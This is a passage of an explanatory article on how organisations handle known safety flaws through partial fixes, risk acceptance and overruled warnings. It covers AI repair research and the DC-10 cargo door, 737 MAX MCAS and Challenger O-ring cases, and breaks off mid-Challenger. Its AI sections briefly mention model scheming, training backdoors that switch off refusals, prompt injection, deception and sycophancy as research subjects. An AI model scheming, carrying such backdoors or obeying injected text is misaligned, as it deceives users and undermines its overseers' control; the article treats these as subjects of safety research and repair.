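# Known safety flaws in AI systems: partial fixes and overruled warnings

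## What a partial fix is and how its failures are counted

Companies and public bodies often learn that a system is unsafe while people are already using it. They can withdraw it, repair it fully, or reduce the problem and keep it running. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often choose the last option, because they keep changing their chatbots, image generators, driving software and software agents after releasing them to the public. The practice is older than AI. Aircraft makers, NASA and the manufacturer of a radiation therapy machine all kept equipment in service after repairs that left part of the danger in place, and in some cases their own staff had objected beforehand.

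A *known flaw* is a safety problem that someone in the responsible organisation has recorded. The word "flaw" covers more than programming errors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. An organisation can therefore know of a flaw for years before it leads to an incident.

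A *partial fix* is a change that lowers the rate or severity of a known flaw without removing it. *GlitchPatch* (2026) describes one such fix. Some language models react erratically to "glitch tokens", fragments of text in their vocabulary that they have learned poorly. On 1,000 harmful prompts per model, each containing a glitch token, three models gave unsafe output 23.4% of the time on average before the repair and 6.1% after it. The repair eliminated about three quarters of the failures but did not remove the flaw.

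An *interim remedy* is a temporary measure, such as an instruction or an inspection, that an organisation uses while it prepares a full repair. A *residual failure* is a failure caused by the original flaw, or a close variant of it, after someone has declared a fix.

*Risk acceptance* is a decision to keep operating with a known flaw. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), a preprint on software security, counts a flaw as remediated only when the shipped product no longer contains it, and treats mitigation as a decision to ship with the flaw. By that definition, anyone who releases a partial fix also accepts a risk, even if nobody calls it that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), gives an AI example. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that a training technique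 could cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may be a risk that the developer accepts.

### Six stages

The history of a known flaw has six stages. It starts with a *signal*, which may be an accident, a complaint or an odd test result. Someone turns the signal into a *report*. A person with authority then makes a *decision* to stop, to repair or to carry on. Engineers apply a *fix*, and someone does a *check* to see whether it worked. If the flaw reappears, that is the *residual failure*, which can be the signal that starts the process again.

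The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, formalises this in eight elements. The programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk, chooses mitigations, applies them, verifies them, accepts the remaining risk and manages it for the life of the system. A designated authority must accept the risk after the programme verifies the mitigations and before anyone is exposed to the hazard. If a known hazard later proves worse in service than the programme had thought, that authority must decide again whether to accept the risk.

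A flaw found in a released product breaks this order, because users are exposed to the risk while the organisation is still working through the stages. AI developers also have less settled rules for accepting a risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the safety frameworks of companies building the most capable models mostly judge risks one at a time, and often omit how the risks add up or leave it implicit. In aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

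### Three fates of a warning

An *internal warning* is a safety concern that a staff member, contractor or appointed adviser directs to people who can act on it. The warning may never reach them, or they may receive it without understanding it. It is *overruled* only if the person with authority understands it and decides against it. These cases look the same from outside because the system keeps running in each. They need different remedies, though, since a better reporting channel doesn't help when a manager has read, understood and rejected the warning.

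The best recent evidence on the first two fates concerns reports from outsiders. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. Reports that did arrive often lacked the details the recipient needed to act. Developers need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name. Staff have other ways to report flaws, but their memos can also get lost or omit the crucial fact.

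Overruling is easier to establish where someone had to sign off on the risk. The Department of Defense requires a record of each risk acceptance, and a representative of the users must formally concur before the authority accepts a serious or high risk. Without such a record, the company and the objector may later disagree about who heard what. Outsiders may never have reason to ask whether a warning was overruled. The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, but, as Sistany points out, it begins only when a vulnerability is actively exploited. A vendor can therefore find, rate and defer a flaw without having to report it under the Act until an attacker uses it. Misunderstanding and overruling can also become hard to tell apart through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard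 come to count as acceptable.

### Kinds of fix

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public-health agency on workplace hazards, puts elimination first, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. It ranks the measures this way because those at the upper levels work "without significant human interaction". The lower ones need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

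The Department of Defense has a similar order, which ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on these last measures alone where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, and no amount of training or warning can move a hazard into the category "eliminated". The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), keeps the aim of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk where not.

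The same principle gives a rough order for the fixes that AI developers use, from least to most dependent on detection or on people.

| Fix | What the developer does | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | Takes away the feature or capability | Nothing further, once it is gone |
| Rollback | Replaces the released version with an earlier one | The earlier version lacking the flaw |
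| Redesign | Changes the structure so that failures are rarer or milder | The new design covering the cases that matter |
| Retraining | Changes the model's learned responses | The change carrying over to inputs outside the training set |
| Output filter | Blocks harmful output before it reaches the user | Correct detection at every use |
| Restricted access | Limits who may use the system, or for what | Sound judgement about people, and limits that hold |
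| Monitoring | Logs and flags dangerous behaviour | Detection, then someone who acts in time |
| Written instruction | Tells users, operators or the model what to do | The reader following it every time |

The boundaries are not sharp. A hard technical limit on access may protect better than a poor filter, and a rollback is only as good as the old version. The CDC advises employers to compare the new risks of any substitute with the original ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes monitoring as mainly supporting detection and escalation, not directly reducing risk, so an alert protects people only if someone acts on it.

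Late discovery pushes organisations towards the controls lower in the table. The CDC notes that elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce into an existing process and often cheapest at the design stage, whereas employers often add the lower controls to processes already running. Those controls are appropriate as interim remedies while better ones are being developed, but they become a problem when the better ones never follow. Sistany argues that this is the likely outcome for the worst flaws, because teams make the easy repairs first and the remaining flaws are more often in the architecture, where a change affects everything built on it. This is an argument about how teams prioritise their work, and he concedes that there are exceptions.

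### Why learned behaviour resists complete repair

An engineer repairs an ordinary program by finding the lines that cause the fault and changing them. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often fix conventional security holes, while many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress on robustness. Prompt injection (text in a page, message or file that an AI system wrongly obeys as an instruction) has also persisted despite many repairs. The difference from conventional security is one of degree, since Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general patch either. There too, the industry blocks particular attacks and adds further layers of defence.

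A language model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts together. No single line of code produces a given response, so a developer cannot remove an unwanted response by deleting code. Instead, the developer trains the model on more examples, or alters its internal signals as it runs, and then checks the output.

Such a repair can fit its examples too closely. *Patcher* (2026) deals with backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker secretly adds during training to switch off a model's refusals. Its review of earlier methods concludes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically overfits to the one reported instance. The symptom disappears, but the mechanism survives and the backdoor re-emerges in other contexts. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove a dangerous capability, have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier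 AI Risk Management* describes them as effective in most situations but easy for a determined user to reverse, and warns that such fragile fixes create unjustified confidence.

The check is also incomplete, because a test set holds only a sample of the inputs users will send. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on inputs just outside the sample. They collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful answers to prompts they should have refused. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, misspellings) and 10 harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or its alarming words. They then tried four repair methods on four small models. All four methods alter the model's internal signals while it runs.

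With one method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals of the harmful prompts rose from 31.2% to 81.5%, so nearly one in five still got an answer. The share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, but its score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only 0.07 points. A developer who looked only at the general score would have missed this loss. Other pairings of method and model did much better (one refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones), but none refused every harmful prompt. These are small models with repairs applied at run time, so the figures are a poor guide to what a large company can achieve by retraining.

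However, retraining a model to fix one fault can worsen another. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a patch for toxic language brought an older Llama model's toxic-output rate down to 43%. When the researchers trained patches for different risks one after another, the rate climbed back to 85%. Averaging three separately trained patches into one left it at 99%, no better than with no patch. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) suggests that this happens because these behaviours are linked inside the model. Its researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on datasets that each aimed to induce one kind of failure. Each dataset increased its own failure most but also increased others.

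It is unclear how general that link is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models consistently developed broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning, and stopping the training earlier often prevented it with a modest loss in task performance.

The strongest evidence for thorough repair comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They set AI agents to devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety). For all ten, the top method beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen, and three checks of general ability showed little loss. The agents had to improve several tests at once, because the gains did not generalise when they optimised for a single benchmark.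 An organisation that repairs only the example in a complaint is likewise optimising for a single test. Even the good methods only reduced the failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further training, which undid the toxicity patch.

### Counting failures

Suppose a developer applies a fix, runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure. Let $p$ be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence:

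$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the statisticians' *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 1,000 daily failures, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. The Department of Defense generally reserves the label "improbable" for hazards below one in a million. A developer would need about three million test runs without a failure to show that rate per use by testing alone.

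The formula also makes a fix look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten prompts are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Users who are looking for the flaw do not pick their inputs at random, and ordinary users may write in languages that the test set barely covers, in which current models tend to be less safe.

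Growth in use can cancel out a real drop in a system's failure rate. A system that is used 100,000 times a day and fails 1% of the time produces 1,000 failures a day. If the developer cuts the rate by 90%, to 0.1%, while use grows tenfold, to a million a day, there are still 1,000 failures a day. The developer can truthfully announce a 90% reduction, and each user is safer, but the public as a whole suffers as much harm as before. An honest account therefore gives both the failure rate and the number of failures.

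The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current risk management techniques are flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and miss them independently, only 1% gets past both. If both miss the same outputs, 10% still gets through, so layering helps more when the layers miss different outputs.

Organisations can also count flaws instead of failures. Sistany uses *remediation coverage*, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. A team that confirms 100 flaws and removes 60 before release has a coverage of 60% and ships with 40 known flaws, including any it has only mitigated. Sistany acknowledges that the ratio also rises when a team searches less thoroughly and finds fewer flaws, so he wants companies to publish the scope of the search next to the figure.

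## The DC-10 cargo door and the Boeing 737 MAX: airliners kept flying on an interim remedy

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, and in October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX dived into the Java Sea. Within weeks of each accident, the manufacturer and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had identified the flaw. They kept both types in service, relying on bulletins, checks and instructions while engineers worked on a fuller repair. Everyone on board died when another DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974 and when another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019.

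### How the DC-10's door could look locked

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft tended to push it open. An electric motor drove four latches around rollers on the door sill. When the latches closed fully they went "over centre", a position from which pressure on the door could not force them back. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a lockpin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins could not slide into place. The handle was then supposed to stay out and the vent door to stay open, so that the aircraft could not build up pressure.

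The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973) explains how this protection failed on 12 June 1972. At Detroit, the worker closing the door could not move the handle with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The vent door closed slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft go. The manufacturer later found in tests that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle without engaging the pins. The force bent the tube carrying the pins until its end touched the warning light's switch, which needed less than an eighth of an inch of travel. The handle, vent door and light all falsely indicated that the door was locked because they depended on the same linkage. They added little protection to one another, like two AI filters that miss the same harmful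 outputs.

At about 11,750 feet, the pressure sheared the two bolts that held the latch motor to the door, and the door tore away. The manufacturer estimated that a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch was enough to shear them. The hold lost its air at once, but the passenger cabin above it was still pressurised, so the cabin floor took the full load. A difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch puts nearly 650 pounds on every square foot. Other holds on the DC-10 had vents that let cabin air escape, but this one had none, and the floor beams broke. The cables to the tail and rear engine ran through those beams. The collapse cut some cables and jammed others, leaving the captain with no rudder and very sluggish elevators. He landed at Detroit, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

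A cargo door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the FAA had ordered a correction. In the spring of 1972, three airlines reported that the latch motors sometimes failed to operate the latches. On 30 May, two weeks before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring to give the motors more power. It presented the fault as a cause of flight delays. American Airlines had not yet fitted the wiring, and the NTSB attributed the half-closed latches at Detroit to low voltage.

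### Dan Applegate's memo

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the DC-10's fuselage and doors as a subcontractor. Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote a memo about the door on 27 June 1972, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. He predicted that more cargo doors would come open over the next 20 years, and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. He addressed the memo to J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's DC-10 support programme, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Applegate argued that successive changes had made the door less safe. He also feared that McDonnell Douglas would leave Convair to take the blame.

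The memo went no further than Convair, and accounts differ on the reason. Design News reports that Applegate's managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew of the danger. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, points to a "reliance clause" in the contract between the companies. Hurt's written reply, which later became public, shows a financial motive. He did not dispute Applegate's facts, but reasoned that Convair had accepted the original design without objecting, and that McDonnell Douglas would treat a warning now as an admission of error and make Convair pay for the changes.

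A Convair manager who understood Applegate's warning therefore overruled him, and the warning never reached McDonnell Douglas or the FAA. The memo probably would not have changed their decision. Nine days after it was written, the NTSB sent the FAA much the same analysis, with the authority of an official investigation.

### Service bulletins instead of a binding order

On 6 July 1972, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle and vent door could not be closed unless the pins had engaged, and relief vents between the cabin and the rear hold. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day in a letter that the NTSB printed with its accident report. He wrote that airlines were already testing the doors every 100 flying hours and would make two of McDonnell Douglas's modifications within 300 hours. He added that the FAA was considering further changes, but that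 complete venting might not be feasible.

FAA staff had also drafted an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates an aircraft type, but the agency never issued it. According to a later FAA account of the Paris crash, McDonnell Douglas proposed to run its own campaign through service bulletins, a manufacturer's notices to airlines, and the FAA agreed. The company gave no official reason at the time. *DC-10 Case* suggests the reason was commercial, since a public directive would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival airliner, and the FAA then had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to police it. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported in 1974 that Shaffer defended the decision by saying a bulletin worked as well as a directive, but congressional records showed that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin.

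The most important of these notices was McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), first issued on 3 July. In it, the company acknowledged that the force needed to close the vent door without the pins was "within the capability of the cargo handlers". Mechanics were to readjust the pins and switches and, on the rear door, fit a small support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. The company listed compliance as "Recommended". On most of the listed aircraft, the work took about 11 hours of labour and kept the aircraft on the ground for three and a half hours. Airlines that ordered promptly got the parts free.

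The bulletin covered aircraft that airlines already had, and McDonnell Douglas committed to modifying most of the others before delivery. One of those, registered TC-JAV, went to Turkish Airlines. Three inspectors signed records stating that the company had made the modification. Time reported that John Brizendine, president of the company's Douglas division, conceded in 1974 that it had not and said that the company did not yet have an explanation.

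The French commission of inquiry found from the wreckage that the door's support plate was missing and that its lockpins and warning switch were wrongly adjusted (findings reproduced in English in *Conclusions TC-JAV*, 2008). Somebody had started the modification by roughly bevelling the lock tube but had never finished it. Tests on a door of the same build showed that, with these faults, the handle would go down without unusual force. The FAA account leaves open the possibility that somebody did force it. But if the commission was right, the door had become more dangerous than the one at Detroit, where the handle had been stiff enough for the worker to notice that something was wrong.

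On 3 March 1974, TC-JAV left Paris for London with a full load of passengers, many of them on board because of a strike at British Airways. The man who closed the rear door had noticed nothing unusual. About ten minutes after take-off the door came off, the cabin floor collapsed, and six people fell from the aircraft. The heavier load made the damage worse than at Windsor, and this time the collapse severed the cables that controlled the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

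Another safeguard was a window in the door that let ground staff see whether the pins were in place, but nobody at Paris had looked through it. The commission considered the window too small. NTSB investigators later inspected several DC-10s and found the pins hard to see even with a flashlight (NTSB, *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29*, 1974). Locking instructions were posted in English, and according to Time, the man who closed the door could not read them.

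The French commission thought the FAA should issue a binding directive whenever safety is at serious risk, whatever the cost. According to the FAA account, a directive might not have saved the aircraft, because anyone checking the records of TC-JAV would have concluded that it already complied. That is a fair objection to an order that required only the plate. But the directive that the FAA issued on 6 March 1974 also required a member of the flight crew to check every cargo door before each flight, and the agency sent inspectors to confirm that airlines were complying. Either measure might have caught the faulty door.

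A better repair had also been available since October 1973, when McDonnell Douglas published a bulletin for a "closed loop" mechanism that kept the vent door open until the latches were engaged and locked. The NTSB judged that this mechanism would achieve what the board had asked for in 1972, and that the directive of 6 March would not. The FAA made the mechanism compulsory on 22 March 1974. The following year it ordered stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners then in service, including Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus models.

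The FAA did not review cargo doors on other types until 1989, after a door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. The electrical fault was different from the DC-10's, but the 747's locks could also bend. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for their slow response to a similar opening on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier.

### MCAS and the objections at Boeing

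Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To make the MAX handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

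The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The pilots could raise the nose again with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would act again five seconds after they released it if the false reading continued. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor set off this cycle more than 20 times. The crew eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

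Boeing staff had raised several concerns, not all of them about this flaw. In December 2015, an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design because it assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within about four seconds.

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the flight deck, objected to a different decision. In an internal complaint that the *Seattle Times* reported in October 2019, he alleged that managers had rejected proposals for "synthetic airspeed" years before the crashes, citing the cost and the possible need to retrain pilots. The system calculates speed from other data and can expose a faulty sensor. Ewbank filed the complaint only after the Ethiopian crash, and he accepted that nobody could be certain the system would have prevented either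 accident. Boeing replied that it had channels for staff concerns and rigorous processes for considering them.

Boeing also overruled a warning from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, though his warning concerned production rather than MCAS. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and late parts were endangering quality, and urged him to stop the line. They met, but the line kept running. After the crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board, and he testified to Congress in December 2019. Boeing answered that his suggestion of a link between production and the accidents was unfounded and that no investigating authority had found one.

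The clearest case of risk acceptance before the crashes was Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, Boeing engineers discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. Boeing reviewed the problem internally, concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and left the correction for a software update planned for 2020. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, and maintained that its own senior leaders had not known about the problem before the crash.

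Boeing argued that pilots did not need the alert to fly the aircraft, but it could have helped mechanics. The faulty sensor had already triggered MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. Indonesian investigators concluded that, without the alert, the crew of that flight could not report that the sensors disagreed, and mechanics had one less clue to the bad sensor.

### An instruction to pilots, and an estimate of the risk

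The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. If the stabiliser moved without a command, pilots were to follow an existing emergency procedure, switching off its electric motor and moving the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. The directive described the symptoms of a false sensor reading but did not name MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. Meanwhile, Boeing began rewriting the software.

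The agency then estimated that the aircraft would have 15.4 more fatal accidents without a repair. National Academies material on the FAA's procedure describes taking immediate action before a full analysis as normal in urgent cases. TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* dates the estimate to 3 December. It was based on an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The estimate was 770 times the agency's threshold for issuing a directive, which was 0.02 according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

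Neither Boeing nor the FAA published it. A House committee released it at a hearing a year later. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric trim motor. At their speed, the air loads on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. US investigators later argued that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their control of speed. The FAA grounded the type on 13 March, after most other regulators had done so and before the software repair was ready.

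### The risk of four months' waiting

A simple estimate of the risk the FAA accepted in the 123 days between the directive and the Ethiopian crash starts by dividing 15.4 accidents by 45 years, which gives 0.34 a year, or about one crash every three years. *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, a Fox Business article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a similar figure of one every two or three years. Over 123 days, a rate of 0.34 a year gives an expected 0.12 crashes, or roughly a one-in-nine chance of at least one.

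This calculation spreads the accidents evenly over the 45 years, but the aircraft would not be spread evenly. Boeing had delivered only a small part of the planned fleet. A fairer calculation multiplies a crash rate per aircraft-year, $r$, by the time that all the aircraft together spend in service:

$$\text{expected crashes} = r \int N(t)\,dt$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of aircraft in service at time $t$. If all 4,800 flew for the full 45 years, they would accumulate 216,000 aircraft-years, so $r$ would be 15.4 divided by 216,000, or about 0.00007. Even if all 387 aircraft in the worldwide fleet at the time of the grounding had flown for the whole 123 days, they would have accumulated only 130 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes is then about 0.009, so the chance of a crash is just under 1%. But most airliners retire well before 45 years. With an average life of 25 years, the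 same 15.4 accidents are spread over fewer aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash in those 123 days rises to about 1.7%.

Simple division therefore overstates the early risk by a factor of roughly 7 to 12. It would understate the risk later, when several thousand aircraft were flying. A month's delay is about 12 times as dangerous with 4,800 aircraft in service as with 387, so an interim remedy that looks tolerable early on becomes less tolerable as more aircraft are delivered.

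A chance of 1% or 2% may help explain why continued flight seemed acceptable to the FAA, though that is a high risk for a few months of service. The figure depends heavily on how pilots respond. DeFazio told the hearing that the FAA had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a false activation. If 10 in 100 failed instead of one, the expected number of crashes in those four months would rise tenfold, to between 0.09 and 0.17. If half failed, it would be between about 0.5 and 0.8.

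Only three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation on a passenger flight, and two of them lost the aircraft. The third, on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Only the Ethiopian crew flew after the directive, so there is little evidence of how well the instruction worked. Still, a crash within four months would have been very unlikely if the FAA's assumption were right, and unsurprising if half of all crews failed. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the agency's method takes something qualitative "and makes it look quantitative".

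The FAA said it had not needed the estimate to recognise the danger. "It was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed," a representative said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, adding that the analysis only gave further context for choosing a remedy. The agency also said that such analyses often overstate the danger, and it told Fox Business that it had issued the directive within about a week. That speed is a good answer to the charge that the FAA ignored the accident, but it does not answer DeFazio's question, which was why the agency thought the directive was sufficient. Nor did the analysis turn out to overstate the danger in this case.

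Boeing argued that the directive reinforced a procedure pilots already knew, and that the procedure worked whatever had moved the stabiliser. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in October 2019 that the company would have decided differently after the Lion Air crash if it had known what it later learned. The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republican members called the committee's report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

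### A person as the last barrier

The French commission criticised the DC-10 remedy for having been voluntary, but the 737 MAX remedy was compulsory from the start and also failed. In 1972, the FAA let airlines decline a physical part that made the door harder to force. In 2018, it required them to adopt a written instruction, a type of measure that ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. Making the instruction compulsory could ensure that pilots received it, but could not make the trim wheel easier to turn.

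Both remedies relied on a person as the last safeguard, but the two tasks were very different. The ground worker at Paris had time to look through the window and reopen the door at no risk to anyone, but the handle had moved normally and the posted instructions were no use to him. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the danger and had the procedure, but they had to identify one fault among several alarms, close to the ground, while the aircraft was gaining speed and the trim wheel was becoming harder to move.

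Both manufacturers assumed that people would perform as the design required. According to the FAA account, one of the flawed assumptions about the DC-10 was that workers would follow the posted instructions. Boeing had evidence against its assumption before the MAX entered service. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

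The eventual repairs relied much less on workers and pilots. With the closed-loop mechanism, a worker could not shut the DC-10's vent door until the latches were locked, however hard he pushed. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The new version acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, a month before Congress reformed the certification of new aircraft.

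## The Space Shuttle's O-rings: an objection overruled the night before launch

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that the joint was faulty, and the evening before launch Thiokol's engineers argued that the weather was too cold to fly. Unlike Dan Applegate's warning about the DC-10, which never left his company, their warning reached NASA as Thiokol's formal recommendation, but Thiokol's managers withdrew it the same night.

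A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the participants within weeks. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces much of their testimony, including the points on which they contradicted one another.

### How the joint sealed, and what cold did to it

Thiokol filled the boosters' steel segments with solid fuel in Utah and sent them by rail to Florida, where workers stacked four to make each booster. At each joint between these segments, called a "field joint", the lower edge of one segment slid into a U-shaped channel on top of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel.

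At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The same pressure bent the metal and widened the gap, which was fully open after about 0.6 seconds. The ring had been squashed in its groove for weeks, and it had to spring back fast enough to follow the metal. If it sprang back too slowly, hot gas blew past and burned it away. The secondary ring was the backup, but the widening gap could leave it loose as well.

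Cold rubber springs back slowly. The Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F. Thiokol's engineers had seen this effect in bench tests in early 1985, when they squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

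### Eight years of tests, damage and waivers

The flaw first showed in 1977, when Thiokol pressurised a motor case with water. The designers had expected pressure to close the joint, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble from this, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. In the first, from January 1978, they warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

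In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure. Marshall accepted in December 1982 that it might not, and moved the joint to "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Such parts needed a waiver to fly, according to the Rogers Commission, and NASA headquarters signed one in March 1983. Signing it meant formally accepting the risk, but not everyone who approved the waiver saw it that way. Glynn Lunney, then manager of the Shuttle programme, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly.

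Meanwhile, gas had begun to reach the rings, which the designers had never intended. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying on this margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.171 inches where the nozzle joined the motor. That ring had never sealed, and only the secondary ring contained the gas.

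Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*, which bars further flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Senior Shuttle managers in Houston and Washington apparently did not know the constraint existed.

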